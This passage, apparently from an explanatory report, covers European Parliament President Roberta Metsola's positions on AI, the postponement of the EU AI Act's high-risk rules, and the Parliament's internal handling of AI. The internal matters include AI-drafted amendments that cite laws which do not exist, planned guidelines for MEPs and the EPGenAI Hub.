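| High-risk uses on the Act's own list, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under EU safety law, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National "sandboxes", where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for certain systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

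The omnibus also added to the AI Act a ban on AI systems that generate sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent, including "nudifier" apps that remove the clothes from a photograph. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It took effect on 2 December 2026, a year before the first of the postponed high-risk rules.

Other changes reduce overlap between the AI Act and existing product rules. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, but the Commission can add equivalent AI safety requirements to the EU's machinery law. For products such as toys and medical devices, the Commission can limit the Act's application where another law already has similar requirements (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

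The best argument for the delay was that the AI Act's duties for listed high-risk uses would otherwise have started in August 2026 with no finished technical standard. These standards, written by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, spell out what the Act's general requirements mean for a particular system, and a company that follows them is legally presumed to comply. The Commission requested them in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025, but the bodies missed both dates. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) argued that the changes would make the Act easier for businesses to apply and keep its benefits for safety and fundamental rights.

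Industry critics thought it did too little. In *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026), published in February, the trade body DIGITALEUROPE urged the two institutions to secure the delay quickly and deal with the Act's deeper problems separately. Otherwise, it warned, Europe could be stuck with those flaws for years. After the vote, the legal scholar Raposo made a similar complaint in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). She considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly provide more time.

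Critics on the opposite side worried that simplification would weaken protection. Almost all the political groups criticised the Commission's wider digital omnibus, which would rewrite the rules on data, and warned against diluting standards to please "Big Tech", according to heise online's *Digital "Omnibus*. Most of those objections concern a separate proposal, but the delay to the AI Act also postpones protections. An employer who uses AI to sort job applicants, for example, has another 16 months before the high-risk duties apply.

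The case for more time is strong because the standards did not exist. But the delay is useful only if the standards arrive, and by October 2026 only one had arrived, which covers how AI providers should manage quality. If the rest are late again, the EU will face the same choice in 2027.

Metsola seems to have made no widely reported comment on the omnibus. Two days after the vote she addressed the European Council, and *Metsola to EU leaders* (European Parliament, 2026) lists enlargement, competitiveness and the EU's next long-term budget as her main themes. She may well have welcomed the omnibus, since it fits her call in Madrid to take stock, but that is an inference. Her duties were formal. The resolution that MEPs adopted on 16 June instructed her to forward the Parliament's position to the Council, the Commission and the national parliaments (European Parliament, 2026).

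### Rimini, Dublin and frontier AI

Metsola spoke about AI again on 26 August 2026 at the Rimini Meeting, an annual political and cultural gathering in Italy. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue* quotes her, in Italian, as saying that Europe would not be a spectator in the global AI race, and that it could and must compete. She argued that, besides economic strength, Europe had a perspective to add that was neither American nor Chinese, and said that people had to remain the ultimate purpose of technology.

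She combined this with a call for less bureaucracy and a stronger single market. As an example, she said the EU's new packaging law placed counterproductive burdens on small companies, according to Euractiv's *Metsola begrüßt Melonis „gesunden Menschenverstand“*. She also endorsed the call by Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, for more "common-sense" solutions. In June 2023 Metsola had said that Europe was leading on AI legislation. In Rimini she described Europe as a competitor that had to keep up, and cited the values she had once credited to the AI Act as a reason for Europe to compete. She did not say how Europe would catch up, or which AI rules, if any, she would change.

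The EU's leaders held their first detailed discussion of AI at an informal summit in Dublin on 13 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), von der Leyen said that Europe was planning seven AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres for developing models, and expected to mobilise about €30 billion for them. António Costa, the European Council's president, called for faster adoption of AI and more investment, but also for supervision and international cooperation. The leaders heard both sides of the debate from guests including Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry while tackling risks* (2026). The press does not appear to have reported any remarks by Metsola at the summit.

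Metsola also does not seem to have taken a public position on extreme risks from AI, such as systems that escape human control, or on slowing the development of the most advanced "frontier" models. By contrast, von der Leyen used her State of the Union speech to the Parliament on 16 September 2026 to back efforts to pace frontier AI and promise closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the United Kingdom and other countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). She told MEPs that she would invite the main AI companies to discuss how the EU could support the industry's own efforts, as reported in The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026).

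Three weeks later, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Act was adequate for dealing with rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Her position makes the problem sound less urgent, but the two are compatible, since a law can cover a risk while governments and companies also try to slow its arrival.

Metsola's silence on frontier AI is not evidence that she supports either side. A President has reason to be careful about questions the Parliament may later vote on, but she still questioned the AI Act in Madrid, so she could have spoken about frontier AI if she had wanted to. Her warning to MEPs in November 2026 concerned the use of AI inside the Parliament, where she has more direct authority.

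## The use of AI inside the Parliament

On 4 November 2026, at an event in the Parliament about how members and staff use AI, Metsola warned MEPs not to rely on it when they write laws. She said that drafting an amendment with AI cannot replace a real debate with colleagues, and that legal research with AI cannot replace the judgement that hard decisions need. Elected members remain responsible for every decision. She also said that the public should know when lawmakers have used AI, because voters must be able to hold them to account.

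Politico Europe reported the event first, and the other accounts, including *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking* (Stanciuc, 2026), draw on its report. The Parliament does not seem to have published the full speech, so only fragments of Metsola's wording are available.

Metsola accepted that AI can help to draft amendments, according to Kitson (2026), in *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*. She did not tell MEPs to stop using it, but her warning to them expressed much the same worry about automation bias that she had raised in 2020 about police and judges.

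### Amendments that cite laws that do not exist

Amendments are the main way for an MEP who is not a rapporteur to change a draft law. Translators put each one into other languages, officials check it, and the rapporteur and the political groups decide whether to support it. The time it took to write amendments used to limit how many a member tabled. A chatbot can produce dozens in minutes, but each one still takes about as much work to handle.

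Several committee chairs warned at a meeting in July 2026 that MEPs and their assistants were relying on AI for amendments and other legislative work, according to *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs* (Stanciuc, 2026). The signs were a surge in amendments needing translation, recognisable drafting styles and occasional references to laws that do not exist.

The invented laws are the strongest of these signs, because chatbots are known for "hallucinations", false statements presented as fact, while a human drafter has little reason to make up a directive. A busy legislative calendar could also explain the extra translation, and people can disagree about style. There seems to be no public count of AI-written amendments, so the size of the problem is uncertain. About 2,100 people, roughly a fifth of the Parliament's staff, use AI every day, but that figure covers all kinds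 of work.

Alessandro Chiocchetti, the secretary-general and head of the Parliament's administration, gave an example at the November event. An MEP had asked an AI tool for legal advice and received a wrong answer, which the Parliament's lawyers needed two days to disprove. The tool was ChatGPT, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Le Parlement européen met en garde contre les dérives de l'IA*. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that correcting an AI error can take far longer than producing it, and that the work can fall to someone other than the person who used the tool.

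Chiocchetti said that drafting and reviewing laws must remain the job of MEPs, though AI can help staff sort through thousands of amendments. Both French chambers already use AI to sort and classify amendments, and the Italian Senate has a program called GEM that helps manage and edit them, according to a survey by COSAC (2026), the conference of parliamentary committees for EU affairs. The Italian Senate also identified a risk that members could use AI for procedural obstruction. A group that wanted to delay a law could flood a committee with plausible amendments with almost no effort.

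### Different rules for staff and for MEPs

The Bureau settled the Parliament's general position on AI on 11 March 2024, two days before the plenary approved the AI Act. According to the Bureau's minutes, quoted in *AI generative software* (Nielsen, 2024), a request for access to the Parliament's documents, "AI should be at the service of Members and the Administration". AI was to help members fulfil their mandates and the administration improve its services.

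Nielsen asked whether helping members included drafting laws and amendments. The Parliament replied with two internal notes, one from the secretary-general on how to govern AI and one from the IT department on using it responsibly. Nielsen also asked for the roadmap mentioned in the minutes, and the Parliament answered that it held no such document.

According to TechRadar's *Parliament has not been immune to AI slop* (2026), the 2024 rules require staff to label any material they produce or modify with AI as "AI-assisted" and bar them from entering sensitive information into AI tools. MEPs, however, do not have to disclose that AI helped them with an amendment, a parliamentary question or a speech.

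The administration is now revising the staff rules and preparing guidelines for MEPs. Chiocchetti said in November that it would soon present the guidelines to the Parliament's leadership. They rest on three principles:

- Be open about using AI.
- Never put sensitive files into a public tool.
- Check all work before it goes out.

The last of these would do the most to reduce the false citations. An MEP who looks up every law a chatbot mentions will catch an invented one, whether or not the amendment is labelled. Labels would let voters and colleagues see how a text was written and read it with more care.

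Guidelines alone would not bind MEPs. The administration can tell officials how to do their jobs because they work for the Parliament, but members answer to voters, and the EU statute that governs their position calls them "free and independent". Members' duties towards the institution, such as publishing their meetings with lobbyists, come largely from the Parliament's rules of procedure, so a binding duty on AI would probably have to go there too. The constitutional affairs committee would examine the change first, and the plenary would then have to adopt it by a majority of all members (361 of 720).

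The Parliament seems to have seen this gap as a problem before the November event. It was one of seven respondents to COSAC's survey, which closed in February 2026, that listed the lack of a formal AI policy, or difficulty in adopting one, among their main problems. Other chambers offer only partial models. Poland's lower house, for example, adopted binding rules in November 2025, but they cover only its employees.

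### The EPGenAI Hub

The administration is also building its own AI platform, the EPGenAI Hub, so that MEPs and staff do not have to paste draft laws into public chatbots. It was testing the platform in July 2026 and hoped to start rolling it out as early as September, but press accounts in early November still described it as under development.

TechRadar lists five models or services on the platform: Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and ChatGPT, Mistral Small, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The Hub uses both the Parliament's own infrastructure and external hosting. Llama, GPT-OSS and Mistral Small are available for download, so the Parliament can run them on its own machines without sending text outside. ChatGPT and Claude run on servers that their makers or cloud companies control.

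The Parliament plans to use its own systems for sensitive work and keep commercial tools available for less sensitive tasks. Stanciuc names ChatGPT, Claude and Llama as the commercial tools, but Llama could belong to either category, depending on who hosts it. Users will also have to judge what counts as sensitive, which can change from one day to the next. For example, a draft amendment may reveal a group's negotiating position, then become public once the member tables it.

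The European Commission took a similar step two years earlier. In October 2024, it introduced its own tool, GPT@EC, to reduce the risk of staff mishandling its data in outside services, according to its *Commission launches new general purpose AI tool* (2024).

The Hub would protect confidential text, but would not by itself make the answers more accurate, because a model can invent a law as easily on the Parliament's servers as on OpenAI's. An official platform could make matters worse if MEPs assume that the Parliament vouches for its output. The Hub will reduce false citations only if it also helps users check them, for instance by linking each reference to the EU's database of laws.

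The choice of suppliers may also cause disagreement. On 12 November, eight days after Metsola's warning, MEPs adopted a resolution saying that EU institutions in particular should prioritise European AI tools, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). Of the four companies whose models the Hub offers, only Mistral is European. Parliament's own AI centre has published a version of EuroLLM, a European language model, for work on EU legislation, but the press has not listed it among the Hub's models.

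### AI switched off on the Parliament's devices

The Parliament had already disabled built-in AI features, such as writing assistants, on the equipment it issues. Its IT support desk told MEPs about the change by email on 16 February 2026. Some of the features "use cloud services to carry out tasks that could be handled locally", according to the email, quoted in Cyber Daily's *EU Parliament prohibits AI features on lawmaker devices to mitigate cyber risk* (2026). A member who used a tablet's writing assistant to edit a confidential letter might therefore unknowingly send it to an outside company.

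The Parliament's IT department had concluded that it could not guarantee the safety of the AI features, as reported in The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026). It was also still working out how much data the features shared with AI companies. The decision to disable them followed recommendations from the Parliament's cybersecurity and data protection teams, according to CADE's *European Parliament disables AI features on lawmakers’ tablets over data security concerns*. Cyber Daily and CADE mention only tablets, while DigiconAsia's *EU Parliament mandates disablement of AI features on devices of lawmakers* (2026) says that the decision also applied to smartphones and to staff.

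The measure dealt only with the risk that a device might send data away without its user choosing to. Members could still open a public chatbot themselves, and five months later the committee chairs were complaining about that kind of use. The measure also shows that the administration has some power over MEPs without any change to the rules of procedure. It can decide what software comes on a tablet that the Parliament owns, though it can't tell a member how to write an amendment.

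### Who decides

Metsola is the best-known voice on AI in the Parliament, but most of the decisions belong to others:

| Step | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Warning of 4 November 2026 | Metsola, as President |
| General position on AI, March 2024 | The Bureau, after a note from the secretary-general |
| Switching off built-in AI, February 2026 | The IT department, on expert advice |
| Building the EPGenAI Hub | The administration |
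| New guidelines | The administration drafts them and the leadership decides |
| Binding rules for MEPs | The constitutional affairs committee and the plenary |

Metsola chairs the Bureau and so shares responsibility for its 2024 position, but two of her Vice-Presidents are responsible for AI within the Bureau. The European Parliament's *List of allocated responsibilities* (2024) assigns the subject to Sabine Verheyen, a German member of the EPP, and Martin Hojsík, a Slovak liberal, for the first half of the parliamentary term. If the leadership does not settle the guidelines before MEPs elect a new Bureau in January 2027, the task will pass to that Bureau.

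### Binding rules or free choice

Metsola said that the public should know when lawmakers use AI, but press accounts do not report her asking for a binding rule. MEPs who worry about AI also disagree about how strong the response should be. Benifei, the former AI Act rapporteur, told reporters in July that members "must lead by example" as the Act's transparency rules took effect. But those rules would seldom cover an amendment. They require disclosure of some AI-written texts that inform the public, but exempt any text that a person has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for.

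Barry Andrews, an Irish liberal, said that using AI was his colleagues' choice and an understandable one given their workload, but he called such work "core democratic functions which voters elected us to perform". In June he had drafted guidelines that would restrict the use of AI in speeches and policy work by MEPs from his party, Fianna Fáil. He wrote the draft with the help of AI, according to The Irish Times' *Fianna Fáil MEPs propose AI guidelines restricting use in speeches and policy* (2026), and disclosed that he had done so.

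The case for leaving members free to use AI as they choose starts from their mandate. Assistants and lobbyists drafted amendments long before chatbots existed, and the MEP who tabled an amendment was still responsible for it. A duty to disclose would also be hard to define. MEPs work in 24 official languages, and many use software to translate or correct what they write. If every such use required a label, most amendments would carry one and readers would learn very little from it. A rule covering only heavy use would require somebody to decide what "heavy" meant, and nobody can reliably prove that a chatbot wrote a particular sentence.

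When MEPs drew up the Parliament's 2026 budget estimates, they also welcomed €1 million for AI and called for greater use of it to save time and money, while noting the ethical and data protection risks, according to the European Parliament. Europe.Table's *EU legislation* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the legal affairs committee broadly backed a report by Jörgen Warborn, a Swedish EPP member, that called for AI tools to help make EU legislation more professional.

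But an MEP's freedom to choose tools does not include a right to make others correct the resulting mistakes. When an MEP tables an amendment based on a law that does not exist, translators, lawyers and other members all lose time, and the error could reach the final text unnoticed. MEPs already accepted some limits on their freedom when they adopted disclosure rules after the Qatar scandal.

The strongest case is for a binding duty to check. Officials can find out in minutes whether a cited law exists, and if it doesn't, they can send the amendment back without asking who or what wrote it. Members could still use any tool they like. There is a good democratic argument for a duty to disclose AI use, but it would depend mostly on members' honesty. It might work better at first as a guideline, with a clear exception for translation and spelling.

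Training would need no change to the rules. In COSAC's survey, seven parliaments or chambers said they had trained both their members and staff to use AI. The European Parliament had trained only its staff.

A majority for binding rules is possible. The resolution of 12 November, in which Parliament also said that AI should not replace human political responsibility, passed by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. That is 44 more votes than a change to the rules of procedure would need. But the resolution imposed no duties on the MEPs who voted for it, and some of them may be less willing to support a rule about their own amendments.
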